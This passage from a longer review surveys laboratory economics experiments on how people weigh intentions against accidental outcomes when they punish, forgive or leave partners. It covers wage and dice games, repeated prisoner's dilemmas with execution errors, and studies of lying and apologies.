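Charness and Levine (2007), in *Intention and Stochastic Outcomes*, kept the human choice and added luck afterwards. The working paper, *The Road to Hell* (2004), gives the details. The participants were 244 students at two Californian universities, half playing firms and half playing workers. In the second of two versions of the game, each firm had $14 and paid its worker either $4 or $8. A coin toss then moved $2 from the firm to the worker or from the worker to the firm. The worker knew both the wage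 and the result of the toss, and could give up $1 to cut the firm's payoff by $4, give up $1 to raise it by $4, or do nothing.

A worker could thus end up with $6, and the firm with $8, either because a generous firm had been lucky at the worker's expense or because a mean firm had been unlucky:

| Wage chosen | Worker's luck | Worker has | Firm has | Workers who punished | Workers who rewarded |
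|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| $4 | Bad | $2 | $12 | 42% | 2% |
| $4 | Good | $6 | $8 | 40% | 2% |
| $8 | Bad | $6 | $8 | 9% | 14% |
| $8 | Good | $10 | $4 | 5% | 58% |

Workers with identical earnings were more than four times as likely to punish a firm that had chosen the low wage as one that had chosen the high wage. Workers who ended up with $6 through good luck punished the low-wage firm almost as often as those who ended up with $2. When bad luck reduced their earnings, workers rarely punished a high-wage firm, but the firm lost most of its reward.

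Rewards may have dropped because the firm gained from its worker's bad luck. In the first version of the game, the coin changed only the worker's pay, and 39 per cent of unlucky workers still rewarded a high wage. In the second version, only 14 per cent did. There the firm received the $2 its worker lost, as a player benefits when an execution error turns their cooperation into defection. This is only a likely explanation, because the two versions used different students and the 14 per cent is 3 decisions out of 22. The finding about intention is stronger because it appeared in both versions.

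### The dice game

Cushman, Dreber and colleagues (2009), in *Accidental Outcomes Guide Punishment in a “Trembling Hand” Game*, came to almost the opposite conclusion. One player divided $10 by choosing one of three dice. The selfish die gave her all $10 on four of its six faces, an even split on one and nothing on the last. Another die usually produced an even split, and the third usually gave everything to the other player, but any die could produce any of the three results. Her choice of die therefore showed her intention even when the roll produced a different outcome.

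The other player could then add up to $9 to her earnings or subtract up to $9, at no cost to himself. Before he knew her choice, he wrote down a response to each of the nine combinations of die and result. Both players knew that the experimenters would carry out his response in only one game in ten, so she had little reason to choose a fair die merely to avoid punishment.

Thirty pairs played this version at Harvard, and the 30 responders divided as follows:

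| What the response depended on | Responders | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Both intention and outcome | 14 | 46.7% |
| Outcome alone | 11 | 36.7% |
| Neither (always added $9) | 5 | 16.7% |
| Intention alone | 0 | 0% |

On average, a selfish result lowered the response by $4.29 compared with an even split, whichever die had produced it, while choosing the selfish die rather than the fair one lowered it by only $1.47. A player who meant to be fair and was unlucky therefore did worse than one who meant to be selfish and failed. Misunderstanding probably doesn't explain this, because when the responders had to guess which die the other player would choose, 28 of the 30 explained their guess by the die's most likely result. Even the 14 who took account of intention reacted more than twice as strongly to a selfish result as to a selfish choice.

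Although players who can see each other's intentions should in theory leave accidents unpunished, most of these responders did not.

Cushman and colleagues also ran two comparison games, again with 30 pairs each. In one, the first player had to roll a single die on which all three results were equally likely. Responders still subtracted $2.17 more after a selfish result than after an even split, although nobody had chosen the result. In the other, the first player decided the split, and a selfish split lowered the response by $5.77. The $2.17 for an unequal result, another $2.12 that appeared only when the player had some control over the result, and the $1.47 for a selfish intention add up to $5.76, almost the same amount. Adding them assumes that they do not interact, and each is uncertain because the samples are small.

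### Why the two games disagree

Schächtele and colleagues tried to settle the matter with a game that combined features of both. A player chose one of three wheels of fortune to divide 30 tokens. The responder saw the choice and the result, and could then spend a token to add or remove 3. Choosing the stingy wheel lowered the response by about 4 tokens compared with the fair wheel. A stingy result lowered it by about 1, too little to distinguish from chance. Only 16 people took part, 8 of them as responders, and each responder played 16 rounds with changing partners.

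Schächtele and colleagues suspect that people give more weight to outcomes when they fill in a response to every possible case, as in the dice game, than when they react to something that has just happened. They also suspect that intention counts for more when play is repeated, even with new partners. Their data give the first idea only limited support. When all 16 participants later responded hypothetically to each of the nine combinations, both intention and outcome mattered, and the average responses were much like those in the real game.

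The accidents also differed in severity. In the dice game, a player who chose the fair die could leave her partner with nothing out of $10. The worst result in the wheel game was 10 tokens out of 30, and in the wage game a worker whose firm had meant well never got less than $6. People may excuse a small accident more readily than a large one, but none of these experiments varied the size of the accident alone, so this remains a guess. The cost of punishing may matter too, since responders in the dice game could punish for free, while those in the other two had to give something up.

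All three games also show the responder what the other player chose, which real victims rarely get to see. In a second experiment, with 16 new people, Schächtele and colleagues hid the choice of wheel. After seeing the result, the player who had chosen announced which wheel it was, and could lie. Players chose the stingy wheel in 104 of 128 rounds, but admitted it in only 15 of those. The announcements were almost useless as evidence, because players had chosen the stingy wheel 80 per cent of the time when they claimed to have chosen the fair one and 79 per cent of the time when they admitted choosing the stingy one.

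Responders disbelieved the announcement in 62.5 per cent of rounds, yet they identified the true wheel only 58 per cent of the time. They would have been right 81 per cent of the time if they had always assumed the worst. Responders still reacted to what players said. A player who claimed to have been generous ended up about 2 tokens worse off than one who claimed to have been fair, and responders punished an admitted stingy choice less than they had punished one they could see. They seem to have given some credit for honesty and treated an implausible claim of good intentions as a further offence.

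### Why punish an accident?

Inequality aversion is the simplest explanation. A responder who got nothing while the other player got $10 may want to narrow the gap, whoever is to blame. Raihani and Bshary (2019), in *Punishment*, go further and argue that people often punish to level or improve their position relative to the target, a motive that requires no wrongdoing. This fits the game in which one die decided everything and accounts for about half of the $4.29, but not the rest, because the sums of money were the same in both games.

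Inequality aversion can also lead people to pay some attention to intention. *Rewards and punishments* (2016), a theoretical paper, distinguishes people who care about how unequal the result is from people who care about how fair the prospects were beforehand. It shows that those who put a large weight on prospects reward and punish according to intent. The selfish die gives the player who rolls it $7.50 out of $10 on average, so someone who minds unfair odds would object to that choice even if it happened to produce an even split, but would not punish an unlucky roll of the fair die.

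Another explanation is that people treat a bad outcome as evidence of carelessness, which is often sensible. If half of all suppliers are careful and deliver late one time in twenty, and the other half are careless and deliver late one time in five, then a late delivery raises the probability that a supplier is careless from 50 to 80 per cent. But nobody can roll a die carelessly, and the responders knew which die the player had chosen. The explanation works for the dice game only if people blame bad outcomes on carelessness out of habit, even where carelessness is impossible.

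Cushman and colleagues favor the view that punishment teaches the offender. If two people will meet again, punishing an accident can make the offender more careful, but only if care makes a difference. That would explain why responders punished a bad result more when the player had some control over it. They add that judging by results protects victims from being deceived about intentions. But neither reason applies to an anonymous game played once with the choice of die in plain view, and the player who chose the fair die had nothing to learn. Cushman and colleagues accept this and suggest that people bring a disposition formed in longer relationships to the laboratory.

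### Punishing a partner or leaving

If people punish accidents to teach, they should stop caring about accidents when their response teaches nothing. Martin and Cushman (2015), in *To Punish or to Leave*, tested this with 117 students at Brown University. One player divided $4 by choosing to roll a fair or a selfish die. The fair die split the money evenly two times in three and otherwise gave the roller everything, and the selfish die reversed these odds. Some responders could add or subtract up to $2 from the roller's payoff for free, with a one in twelve chance that the change would take effect. Others could keep the same partner for a second round or switch to a new one.

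Of the 31 who could punish, 14 responded to intention and 14 to outcome, including some who responded to both. Of the 31 who could leave, 24 responded to intention and 8 to outcome. The lesson explanation predicts this difference. A victim deciding whether to leave wants to know how the partner will behave next time, and the choice of die is a better guide to that than the roll. Martin and Cushman argue that if people punished accidents only because bad results upset them or made them suspect carelessness, bad results should influence decisions to leave just as much.

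The difference in attention to outcomes is less certain than it looks. Twelve of those who could punish gave the same response to everything, mostly adding the full $2. With them included, the share responding to outcomes was 45 per cent for punishing and 26 per cent for leaving, a difference that could easily be chance in a sample this size. It became statistically clear when Martin and Cushman excluded the twelve, or when they added the hypothetical answers of the players who had rolled the dice.

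The experiment also doesn't single out the lesson explanation. Inequality aversion predicts much the same result, since subtracting money narrows a gap and changing partners doesn't. Responders who could leave had a financial reason to think about the partner's choice of die, which the free punishers lacked. A partner who used the fair die again would give them $1.33 on average in the next round, compared with $0.67 from one who used the selfish die again. Punishers could have benefited from teaching a lesson only in a pilot where they played a second round with the same partner. Martin and Cushman report that almost all of them declined to punish or reward in that pilot because they feared retaliation.

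Loustau, Glassman and colleagues (2024), in *The impact of group membership on punishment versus partner rejection*, repeated the comparison online with far more people. The game was nearly the same, with $1 to divide. In the second of their two studies, 600 Americans could either take 30 cents from the partner or not, or else either keep the partner or not:

| Partner's choice | Result | Responders who punished | Responders who left |
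|---|---|---|---|
| Fair | Equal | 10% | 4% |
| Fair | Unequal | 48% | 45% |
| Selfish | Equal | 18% | 44% |
| Selfish | Unequal | 63% | 87% |

Intention again mattered more for leaving than for punishing. A selfish choice raised the share who punished by 8 to 15 percentage points and the share who left by 40 to 42. But outcomes also mattered a great deal for both decisions. An unlucky result raised the share who left by as much as a selfish choice did. Nearly half left a partner who had chosen the fair option and been unlucky, although a stranger was no more likely to choose that option.

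This is hard to reconcile with the idea that people attend to accidents only when they can teach the other player something. It is consistent with the view that a bad outcome affects people's judgement generally, or that some participants were not thinking very hard. Loustau and colleagues suspect that online participants were less attentive than students in a laboratory, and found that intention mattered more to participants who answered the comprehension questions correctly on the first attempt.

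### Punishing the other side

Loustau and colleagues mainly wanted to know whether people treat members of their own group more leniently. In the first study, they put 659 participants in Team Cat or Team Owl by the first word each spotted in a puzzle. In the second, they grouped people by their views on abortion and added partners who took no side.

Even the arbitrary teams affected punishment slightly, with people taking an average of 3 cents from a member of the other team and 1 cent from one of their own. Views on abortion mattered more. People punished 42 per cent of the time when the partner was on the other side, 33 per cent when the partner was neutral and 29 per cent when the partner agreed with them. The gap between opponents and neutral partners was larger than the gap between neutral partners and allies, so hostility to opponents seems to explain more of the bias than favouritism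 does. People left opponents 47 per cent of the time, neutral partners 45 per cent and allies 44 per cent, and Loustau and colleagues conclude that group membership had no effect on leaving.

These responders did not have to guess the partner's intention, because they answered separately for a fair and a selfish choice. The bias in punishment therefore can't have come from thinking that opponents had worse intentions in that round. The bias may be larger in disputes where intentions are hidden and people can also assume hostility. The result for leaving is weaker evidence, because anyone who left got a new partner from the same group and so could not avoid opponents by rejecting one.

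### Punishment the target never learns of

*The Value of Vengeance and the Demand for Deterrence* (Crockett, Özdemir and Fehr, 2014) separated the wish to teach from the wish to hurt by using the fact that punishment cannot teach someone who doesn't know he was punished. The 111 punishers, all men, each played 54 one-shot games with different people. The punisher and a bystander each entrusted 5 Swiss francs to a third player, the trustee. The money was multiplied by a factor that the trustee did not know, and he returned none, a quarter or half of it. The punisher then received a further payment and could spend up to 5 francs of it on punishment, with each franc spent taking 2 francs from the trustee.

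In some games, the trustee later got a letter saying whether and how much the punisher had punished him. In others, he got no letter, and he could not work out the punishment from his final payment because he did not know how much he had originally received. The punishers had to pass a quiz on this before they began. In a third set of games, a computer decided how much the trustee returned.

The punishers spent more to punish trustees who returned nothing than to punish fairer ones, even when the punishment was secret. They also spent more when the trustee had decided to return nothing than when the computer had, so secret punishment was not just a way of reducing inequality. They punished more often and more heavily when the trustee would find out, which suggests that they also wanted to send a message. When the bystander was the victim, the pattern was the same but the punishment was lighter.

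The secret-punishment results show that people will spend money to hurt someone who treated them badly on purpose, even when doing so can't improve his behavior. They don't show whether people punish accidents for the same reason, because the trustees had either full control over the result or none. Martin and Cushman could accept the finding and keep the lesson explanation. They think people feel a wish for retribution, which took its present form because retribution often teaches. On that view, people might punish accidents even in secret, so the explanation is difficult to refute with a game of this kind.

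Asking people about their motives is unlikely to help much. After the games, Crockett and colleagues had the punishers rate their reasons on a five-point scale. Deterrence averaged 3.06 and retribution 1.75. Punishers who rated deterrence highly spent more when the trustee would find out, but retribution ratings were unrelated to how much people spent on punishing in secret.

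## Repeated games in the laboratory

People who punish accidents in a one-shot game may be applying habits they formed in longer relationships. Repeated games are a better place to look for those habits, because punishing or forgiving a defection affects what the partner does next, and the victim can use earlier rounds to judge the partner's intent.

### Giving the benefit of the doubt

Fudenberg, Rand and Dreber (2012), in *Slow to Anger and Fast to Forgive*, had 384 people at Harvard play a repeated prisoner's dilemma with execution errors. In each round, a player could give up 2 points to give the partner 3, 4, 5 or 8 points, depending on the session. The computer reversed one choice in eight at random. Players learned when it had reversed their own choice, but they saw only their partner's final move. After each round there was a 7/8 chance of another, so games averaged about eight rounds,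 and then everyone got a new partner.

If the benefit is only 3 points, accidents make cooperation too fragile to be worthwhile for selfish players. Suppose both players cooperate until either defects, by accident or on purpose, and then defect for good. Each expects about 3.3 points from the whole game, but a player who defects from the start against such a partner expects about 3.5. Fudenberg and colleagues calculate that the only equilibrium in this version is for both players to defect in every round. With a benefit of 4 or more, cooperation can be an equilibrium.

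These are the results from the last four games of each session:

| Points that cooperating gives the partner | 3 | 4 | 5 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Choices to cooperate | 32% | 49% | 61% | 59% |
| Cooperated again after a partner's first defection | 29% | 63% | 67% | 66% |
| Returned to cooperation after punishing | 15% | 18% | 33% | 32% |

(The text of the paper gives 17 per cent in place of 29, but its table and the later paper by the same researchers give 29.)

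Once cooperation could be an equilibrium, players overlooked about two thirds of first defections. In a questionnaire afterwards, many said they had given their partner the benefit of the doubt because a first defection might have been an error. Control sessions without errors, in which every defection was deliberate, support this explanation. With a benefit of 8, players overlooked 42 per cent of first defections in these sessions, compared with 66 per cent at an error rate of 1/8 and 77 per cent at 1/16. Fudenberg and colleagues found it surprising that players were more lenient at an error rate of 1/16 than at 1/8, and they did not explain it.

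Waiting is sensible, as a simple calculation shows. With a benefit of 8 and an error rate of 1/8, 76 per cent of players chose to cooperate in the first round. Suppose that the other 24 per cent always chose to defect. If a partner defects in the first round, the probability that it was an accident is only 31 per cent. If he defects again in the second, the probability that he is a cooperator who had two accidents falls to 6 per cent. But if he cooperates in the first round and defects in the second, the probability that the defection was an accident is 76 per cent, and if he cooperates twice before defecting, it is 96 per cent. A victim who forgives once and waits another round learns a great deal about her partner, and loses only 2 points if he is hostile.

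### Working out a strategy from choices

Researchers can see a player's choices but not the strategy behind them. Fudenberg and colleagues used a method that Dal Bó and Fréchette had developed for games without errors. They drew up a list of candidate strategies, each of which prescribes a choice after any sequence of moves. They assumed that every player followed one of these strategies but sometimes chose the wrong move by mistake, separately from the computer's reversals.

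Suppose a player cooperates for five rounds and then defects, while her partner's moves in the first five rounds are cooperate, defect, cooperate, defect, defect. If players slip one time in ten, her choices have these probabilities under four strategies:

| Strategy | Choices that don't fit | Probability of her six choices |
|---|---|---|
| Tit-for-two-tats | 0 | 0.53 |
| Always cooperate | 1 | 0.059 |
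| Tit-for-tat | 2 | 0.0066 |
| Always defect | 5 | 0.000009 |

Her choices are 81 times more likely if she was playing tit-for-two-tats than tit-for-tat. A computer makes this calculation for every player, then finds the mixture of strategies and the slip rate that make everyone's choices most likely. Accidents help identify strategies, because two players who always cooperate never reveal how they would respond to a defection.

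By this method, lenient strategies made up 18 per cent of the total when the benefit was 3 points and 60 to 63 per cent when it was higher. With a benefit of 8, tit-for-two-tats was the most common lenient strategy, at 20 per cent, while tit-for-tat made up only 7 per cent. Nobody seemed to play win-stay, lose-shift, although it is an equilibrium in that version of the game and evolutionary theorists favour it.

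These shares depend on which strategies are on the list. When Fudenberg and colleagues tested the method on simulated players, it recovered their strategies well but could miss any that fewer than one player in twenty used. In *It's Payback Time*, Bigoni, Casari and colleagues reanalysed the Harvard data with an additional strategy called Payback, which resembles tit-for-tat but can be an equilibrium. Payback took most of the support that the original analysis had given to tit-for-tat. The counts of how often players overlooked a first defection don't depend on a list of strategies.

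*I'm just a soul whose intentions are good* (Arechar, Dreber and colleagues, 2017) suggests that the original list also left out contrition. The study ran similar games with 312 participants at Nottingham and added "apologetic tit-for-tat", under which a player who has defected by accident accepts the partner's reprisal without retaliating. In games without communication, this strategy accounted for an estimated 33 per cent of the total when the benefit was 4 points and 19 per cent when it was 3. A sizeable minority therefore seem to behave somewhat as contrite tit-for-tat prescribes, at least when the computer tells them that they have made an error.

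Leniency was also profitable at Harvard. With a benefit of 8, a player using tit-for-two-tats could expect 29.7 points a game against the estimated mixture of opponents, while one who always defected could expect 21.0. With a benefit of 3, always defecting earned the most points. Yet 16 per cent of players defected in more than 85 per cent of all rounds with a benefit of 8, so they had little chance to find out what cooperation would have earned them.

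A player who defects every other round can exploit tit-for-two-tats, much as a player who occasionally defects on purpose can exploit the Derived Belief Strategy. Yet the researchers found almost nobody who exploited lenient partners this way. The best such strategy they considered would have earned only 0.2 per cent more than the best one in use, so players had little to gain by discovering it.

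Fudenberg and colleagues also tested whether players were lenient out of kindness by giving each participant money at the end of the session to share with a stranger. People who gave more were no more likely to have overlooked a defection, which suggests that most leniency was a way of earning points.

### Showing players the intended move

The same three researchers, Rand and colleagues, then removed the uncertainty about intent by showing each player both the move the partner had chosen and the move that took place. They used benefits of 3 and 8 points and the same error rate of 1/8, and compared the results with games in which intentions were hidden and games without errors.

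| Choices to cooperate | Intentions visible | No errors | Intentions hidden |
|---|---|---|---|
| Benefit of 3 | 60% | 49% | 32% |
| Benefit of 8 | 75% | 78% | 59% |

People who could see each other's intentions cooperated about as much as people who never had accidents. The 11-point gap in the first row could be due to chance. Showing intentions raised cooperation most with the small benefit, where it also changes what a selfish player should do. In the best equilibrium when intentions are visible, both players ignore accidents and cooperate until one of them deliberately defects. Each can then expect 7 points from a game, while a player who defects from the start can expect only 3.25.

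Most players came close to that. When the partner's intended and actual moves differed, the player's next choice matched the intention 82 per cent of the time. By the strategy estimates, slightly more than half of players responded to intentions alone, and others always cooperated or always defected. Intentions mattered far more here than in the dice game, where none of the 30 responders went by intention alone. Results from one-shot games vary, though. *Reciprocity and Uncertainty* (Gago, 2020) found that people in one such game punished unkind intentions whatever the outcome and forgave accidents.

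The results may differ from those of the dice game partly because of how the experimenters describe chance. Rand and colleagues asked 96 people online to judge a player who had chosen the cooperative option but ended up harming the partner. One group read that the computer sometimes changes a player's choice. The other read that each option was a lottery, with the same odds as in the first description. On a scale from 1 to 7, the first group rated the intentionality of the harm 2.27 and the second rated it 3.33. A player who picks a die knowingly takes the risk of a bad roll, whereas a player whose move the computer changes seems to be a victim too.

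The hidden-intention sessions took place before the visible-intention sessions, and each benefit level had only two visible-intention sessions. Players in a session meet many of the same people, so a few cooperative individuals can influence everyone. Still, the increase appeared at both benefit levels and agrees with the theory's prediction.

### Punitive and tolerant players

A minority of players considered both intention and outcome, but how they combined the two depended on the benefit. With a benefit of 3, an estimated 15 per cent were "punitive", treating a move as cooperation only if the partner had both meant to cooperate and done so. With a benefit of 8, an estimated 19 per cent were "tolerant", treating a move as defection only if the partner had both meant to defect and done so.

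| Partner meant to | Partner's actual move | Punitive player counts it as | Player who goes by intention | Tolerant player counts it as |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cooperate | Cooperation | Cooperation | Cooperation | Cooperation |
| Cooperate | Defection | Defection | Cooperation | Cooperation |
| Defect | Cooperation | Defection | Defection | Cooperation |
| Defect | Defection | Defection | Defection | Defection |

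The estimated punitive strategy didn't respond to an isolated accident. It defected for two rounds only after two bad rounds in a row.

Rand and colleagues find the tolerant players easy to explain. When cooperation earns a lot of points and a partner tries to defect but cooperates by accident, it makes sense to treat this as a fresh start, because the player has lost nothing and may tempt the partner back to cooperation. They offer two possible explanations for the punitive players. One is inequality aversion. The other is that a player hurt by an accidental defection may worry that her partner will now defect on purpose, expecting her to misread the accident and retaliate.

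The first explanation has to account for why fewer people punished accidents in the game where accidents created a larger payoff gap. An accidental defection against a cooperator leaves the two players 5 points apart when the benefit is 3, and 10 points apart when it is 8. Rand and colleagues answer that punishing also puts the relationship at risk. Mutual cooperation earns each player 1 point a round in the first game and 6 in the second, so a player who resents the gap has much more to lose by punishing in the second.

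The second explanation requires that players don't trust their partner to rely on information both can see. The researchers say they can't tell the two explanations apart with their data. An experimenter could separate them by refunding the victim's loss after every accident. The refund would remove the inequality but leave the partner's reason to expect retaliation, so if players still punished, that would be evidence for the second explanation.

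The evidence is stronger for the punitive players than for the tolerant ones. In the raw choices with a benefit of 3, people clearly cooperated less after an accidental defection than after successful cooperation. With a benefit of 8, they cooperated 36 per cent of the time after a partner tried to defect and failed, and 28 per cent after a partner succeeded in defecting, a difference small enough to be chance. Neither habit faded with practice, and the share of players who took account of both intention and outcome was higher in the last four games than in the first four. Both habits lowered a player's expected points very little, so players had little reason to drop them.

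### Is leniency an attempt to read intent?

Rand and colleagues infer that players who overlook a first defection when intentions are hidden are often trying to work out what the partner meant. If so, they should stop overlooking it when they can see the partner's intention. With intentions hidden, only 43 per cent of the cooperative strategies looked back no further than one round. With intentions visible, the figure was 74 per cent for a benefit of 3 and 81 per cent for a benefit of 8, about the same as in games without errors. Players seem to need a longer memory mainly because a single move is weak evidence of a hidden intention.

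The results for leniency are less clear. With a benefit of 8, lenient strategies fell from 81 to 59 per cent of the cooperative strategies when intentions became visible, as the inference predicts. With a benefit of 3, they rose from 31 to 38 per cent. The researchers point out that visible intentions have opposing effects there, because they leave players less to find out but also make partners more cooperative, which makes leniency safer.

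Even with a benefit of 8, most cooperative players remained lenient when they could see that the partner had defected on purpose. Since they knew the defection was not an accident, they probably thought that one defection was not worth ending a profitable relationship over. Players' judgments of intent therefore probably explain part of the leniency in the original experiment, and the value of the relationship explains a good deal of the rest.

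Decision times only partly fit the inference. With a benefit of 8, a typical choice took about 1.8 seconds when intentions were hidden, 1.5 when they were visible and 1.4 when there were no errors. With a benefit of 3, choices were not slowest when intentions were hidden.

In *The Impact of Monitoring in Infinitely Repeated Games*, Aoyagi, Bhaskar and Fréchette (2019) had people play the same game with exact information about past moves, noisy information that both players could see, or noisy information that each saw privately. The last is closest to a perception error. People sustained cooperation in all three versions, and their strategies were more complex and more lenient when the information was noisy. This is more encouraging than the theory of contrite tit-for-tat, in which private disagreement leads to repeated retaliation.

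Bao, Dvorak and Fehrler (2025) gave some players better evidence without showing them the moves. Two players who made the same move always received identical signals, so a player who saw that the signals differed could tell that one of them had defected. But players may not use this clue well. The researchers note other studies in which people struggled to draw correct inferences from correlated information.

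Leniency doesn't always make up for noise. Fudenberg and colleagues found less cooperation at an error rate of 1/8 than at 1/16 or without errors. In *Noisy Payoffs in Prisoner's Dilemma*, Evans and Sesmero (2022) also report that noise reduced cooperation in a game where chance affected the payoffs.

### Saying what you meant to do

Outside the laboratory, players can rarely see a partner's intention, but the partner can tell them about it. Arechar and colleagues added such statements to some of their Nottingham games. With each move, a player had to send either "I chose A" or "I chose B", where A was cooperation. The message did not directly affect payoffs and always arrived unchanged, but the computer still reversed one move in eight. Players chose the message before they knew whether their move would be reversed, so a player who lied was preparing an excuse in advance.

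| | Benefit of 3 | Benefit of 4 |
|---|---|---|
| Cooperation without messages | 25% | 33% |
| Cooperation with messages | 21% | 44% |
| Messages that were false | 32% | 22% |
| Deliberate defections that the player admitted | 60% | 61% |
| Defections with a claim of cooperation that were real accidents | 8% | 24% |
| Players who cooperated, and said so, after such a defection | 14% | 33% |

Almost every lie was a defection that the player described as cooperation. Players who defected were equally honest about it in both games. Players lied less in the game with the larger benefit because they deliberately defected less often. More than nine in ten players lied at least once, but more than half lied in 30 per cent of rounds or fewer.

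With a benefit of 4, players chose to cooperate 44 per cent of the time, so about 10 per cent of all defections were accidents. Among defections where the player claimed to have chosen cooperation, 24 per cent were accidents, more than twice the overall share, but about three in four of these claims were still lies. With a benefit of 3, the same calculation gives about 4 per cent for all defections and 8 per cent for those with a claim.

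Victims gave the claim some weight when the partner had a good record and little otherwise, about as this arithmetic suggests. With a benefit of 4, they forgave 52 per cent of claimed accidents by partners who had cooperated and said so in the previous round, compared with 29 per cent of admitted defections by partners with the same record. They forgave only 16 per cent of claimed accidents when the partner had also claimed an accident in the previous round. The most common strategy in that game, used by an estimated 30 per cent of players, was a version of tit-for-two-tats that punishes an admitted defection at once but accepts one claimed accident before punishing a second.

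When the message and the move disagreed, the next choice matched the message only 34 per cent of the time across both games, compared with 82 per cent for a visible intention.

Arechar and colleagues suggest that messages raised cooperation only where it was already in players' interest. With a benefit of 4, cooperation can be an equilibrium, but it is risky because always defecting is the better choice if half of the other players always defect. Messages made cooperation more worth the risk by helping cooperative pairs survive some accidents. With a benefit of 3, cooperation would be an equilibrium only if players could rely on what they learned about intentions, and they couldn't, because 92 per cent of claimed accidents were lies. The fall in cooperation from 25 to 21 per cent could easily be chance, though chance is a less likely explanation for the larger fall in the first round, from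 39 to 28 per cent. In an experiment at Harvard with the same benefit and error rate, letting players see each other's intentions had raised cooperation from 32 to 60 per cent.

Honesty is harder to explain, because lying earned more points. With a benefit of 3, a player who always defected and always claimed to have cooperated could expect 0.49 points a round, against 0.30 for one who always defected and admitted it. With a benefit of 4, the figures were 1.09 and 0.68, and the liar did almost as well as the cooperative strategies. Yet only an estimated 20 per cent of players lied in this way with a benefit of 3, and 6 per cent with a benefit of 4. Arechar and colleagues think that many people find lying unpleasant, or that the honest defectors never learned how much they could gain by lying.

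Players were also more likely to admit a defection later in a game than at the start. They admitted only about half of their first defections. Later defections were more often reprisals, and a player who is punishing someone has a reason to make that clear.

An earlier draft of the study, *Communicating Intentions in Noisy Repeated Games* (2016), looked at what trusting players gained. It compared players who always opened with honest cooperation to everybody else, in games where the partner's first move came out as a defection but the partner claimed to have chosen cooperation. When the claim was true, the honest cooperators went on to average 1.28 points a round and the others 0.98. When it was a lie, they averaged 0.19 and the others 0.37. The honest cooperators gained more from true claims than they lost on lies, but there were only 20 games with true claims and 33 with lies.

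### Known odds and small stakes

The instructions in these experiments gave the exact error rate, which victims outside the laboratory usually have to guess. The errors were independent of anything a player did, so carelessness could not cause them. In the Harvard and Nottingham games, each player always knew about her own accidents, whereas the two sides in real disputes often disagree about whether a defection was an accident. Games of about eight rounds also leave players little time to build a long record or exploit one.

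The stakes in the 2012 experiment were small. People earned $22 on average for about an hour and a half, including $10 for turning up. With a benefit of 8, a cooperator whose partner defected by accident lost 2 points instead of gaining 6, a difference of about 27 cents. Most people would forgive that more easily than a large loss, but the smaller the loss, the less they also give up by acting on a wish to punish.

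Nearly all the participants came from university laboratories, and results varied between universities. Camerer and colleagues (2016) repeated the Harvard experiment at Caltech and got almost the same result. But when the benefit was 4 and intentions were hidden, people at Nottingham cooperated in 33 per cent of rounds, compared with 49 per cent at Harvard. Arechar and colleagues attributed the gap to differences between the participants or in the lengths of the games. The cooperation rate in these experiments is therefore a poor guide to how much other people would cooperate. The rise in leniency with accidents is a more reliable finding, since Aoyagi and colleagues also observed it.

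When both players are human, it is also hard to isolate how leniency affects a partner, because lenient people tend to bring out cooperation, which makes leniency easier. Van Lange, Ouwerkerk and Tazelaar (2002), whose design Rand and colleagues describe, avoided this problem by having people play a version of the game with errors against a computer that followed either tit-for-tat or tit-for-two-tats. Because the experimenters chose the computer's strategy, they could conclude that its leniency caused any difference in how people responded. However, they told participants that their partners were real people, and anyone who suspected otherwise would have had no reason to wonder what a defection meant.

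## Experiments with apologies and signs of remorse

In the Nottingham games, players had to state their choice before they knew whether an accident would reverse it, whereas an offender apologizes after the harm, knowing what happened. An apology can change the victim's mind about whether the offender meant the harm, whether he regrets it, or how he will behave next time. Experimenters can design experiments that rule out some of these effects. An apology can't persuade a victim that the harm was an accident if she already knows it was deliberate, and she has no need to predict the offender's conduct if she will never meet him again.

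### Apologising for a wrong answer

Fischbacher and Utikal (2010), in *On the Acceptance of Apologies*, designed a prisoner's dilemma in which a victim can't tell deliberate defection from ignorance. The 356 participants played ten rounds, each with a new partner, and started every round with 60 points. To cooperate, a player had to answer a multiple-choice question correctly, such as which of four cities is the capital of Japan. A correct answer took 40 points from the player and gave the partner 120. The second player saw the first player's result before answering, so he could respond to a correct answer with a deliberately wrong one. He would then end the round with 180 points and his partner with 20, whereas two correct answers would have left each with 140.

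The second player could then write the first player a message in his own words, and she could give up points to punish him, losing one point for every five she took away. In one treatment, senders had to pay 5 points for a message. In another, the researchers removed the quiz and players simply chose whether to give up the 40 points, so every defection was plainly deliberate. These are the results when the first player had cooperated and the second had not:

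| | Quiz, free messages | Quiz, messages cost 5 points | No quiz |
|---|---|---|---|
| Offences | 98 | 84 | 44 |
| Offenders who apologised | 41% | 30% | 15% |
| Victims who punished after an apology | 48% | 58% | 71% |
| Victims who punished after no message | 65% | 79% | 57% |

When the offender might not have known the answer, victims punished him less often if he apologised. Offenders who apologised typically gave a reason, such as having thought another answer was right. Only about one offender in twenty wrote outright that he hadn't meant it. Messages that expressed regret without admitting fault, or admitted fault without regret, had no clear effect. Victims who still punished an apologiser took about as many points from him as victims took from someone who had stayed silent. Fischbacher and Utikal conclude that people forgive completely or not at all.

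Fischbacher and Utikal also ran the quiz game without messages, and 52 per cent of victims punished. That is close to the rate for offenders who apologised and well below the rate for those who could have written but didn't. They infer that victims expect an apology and punish offenders who fail to make one. Another explanation is that people who failed honestly usually apologise, so victims treat silence as evidence of a deliberate defection. The game without a quiz gives some support to this second explanation, because victims there could also expect an apology but didn't punish silent offenders more than those who apologised.

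In their abstract, Fischbacher and Utikal go further and warn that an apology strongly increases punishment after a plainly deliberate offence. This rests on very few cases, since only about seven of the 44 offenders apologised, and 71 per cent is therefore about five victims. In their regression for this treatment, the effect of an apology on the chance of punishment is about the same size as its standard error, so it could easily be due to chance. The data are better evidence that an apology stops helping when the intent is plain. Fischbacher and Utikal do cite an earlier experiment by Skarlicki, Folger and Gee (2004), in which people rejected unfair ultimatum offers more often if an apology came with them. They also cite Ohbuchi and Sato (1994), who found that fifth graders accepted an apology only if they thought the harm was unintentional, while second graders took no account of intent.

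Fischbacher and Utikal argue that the apology backfired because people dislike liars, and anyone who claims that a plainly deliberate act was an accident is lying. But a person can sincerely regret something he did on purpose, and "I am sorry" would then be true. Regret was hard to believe in this game because the offender had seen his partner cooperate, decided to keep his 40 points anyway, and expressed regret moments later. Giving back some of the points might have made his regret more believable, but he had no way to do so.

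### Who apologises, and can the victim tell?

Offenders apologised after 41 per cent of offences when victims could punish them, and after 9 per cent when victims could not. Fischbacher and Utikal conclude that people apologise to avoid punishment rather than out of remorse. But the threat of punishment also changed who committed the offences.

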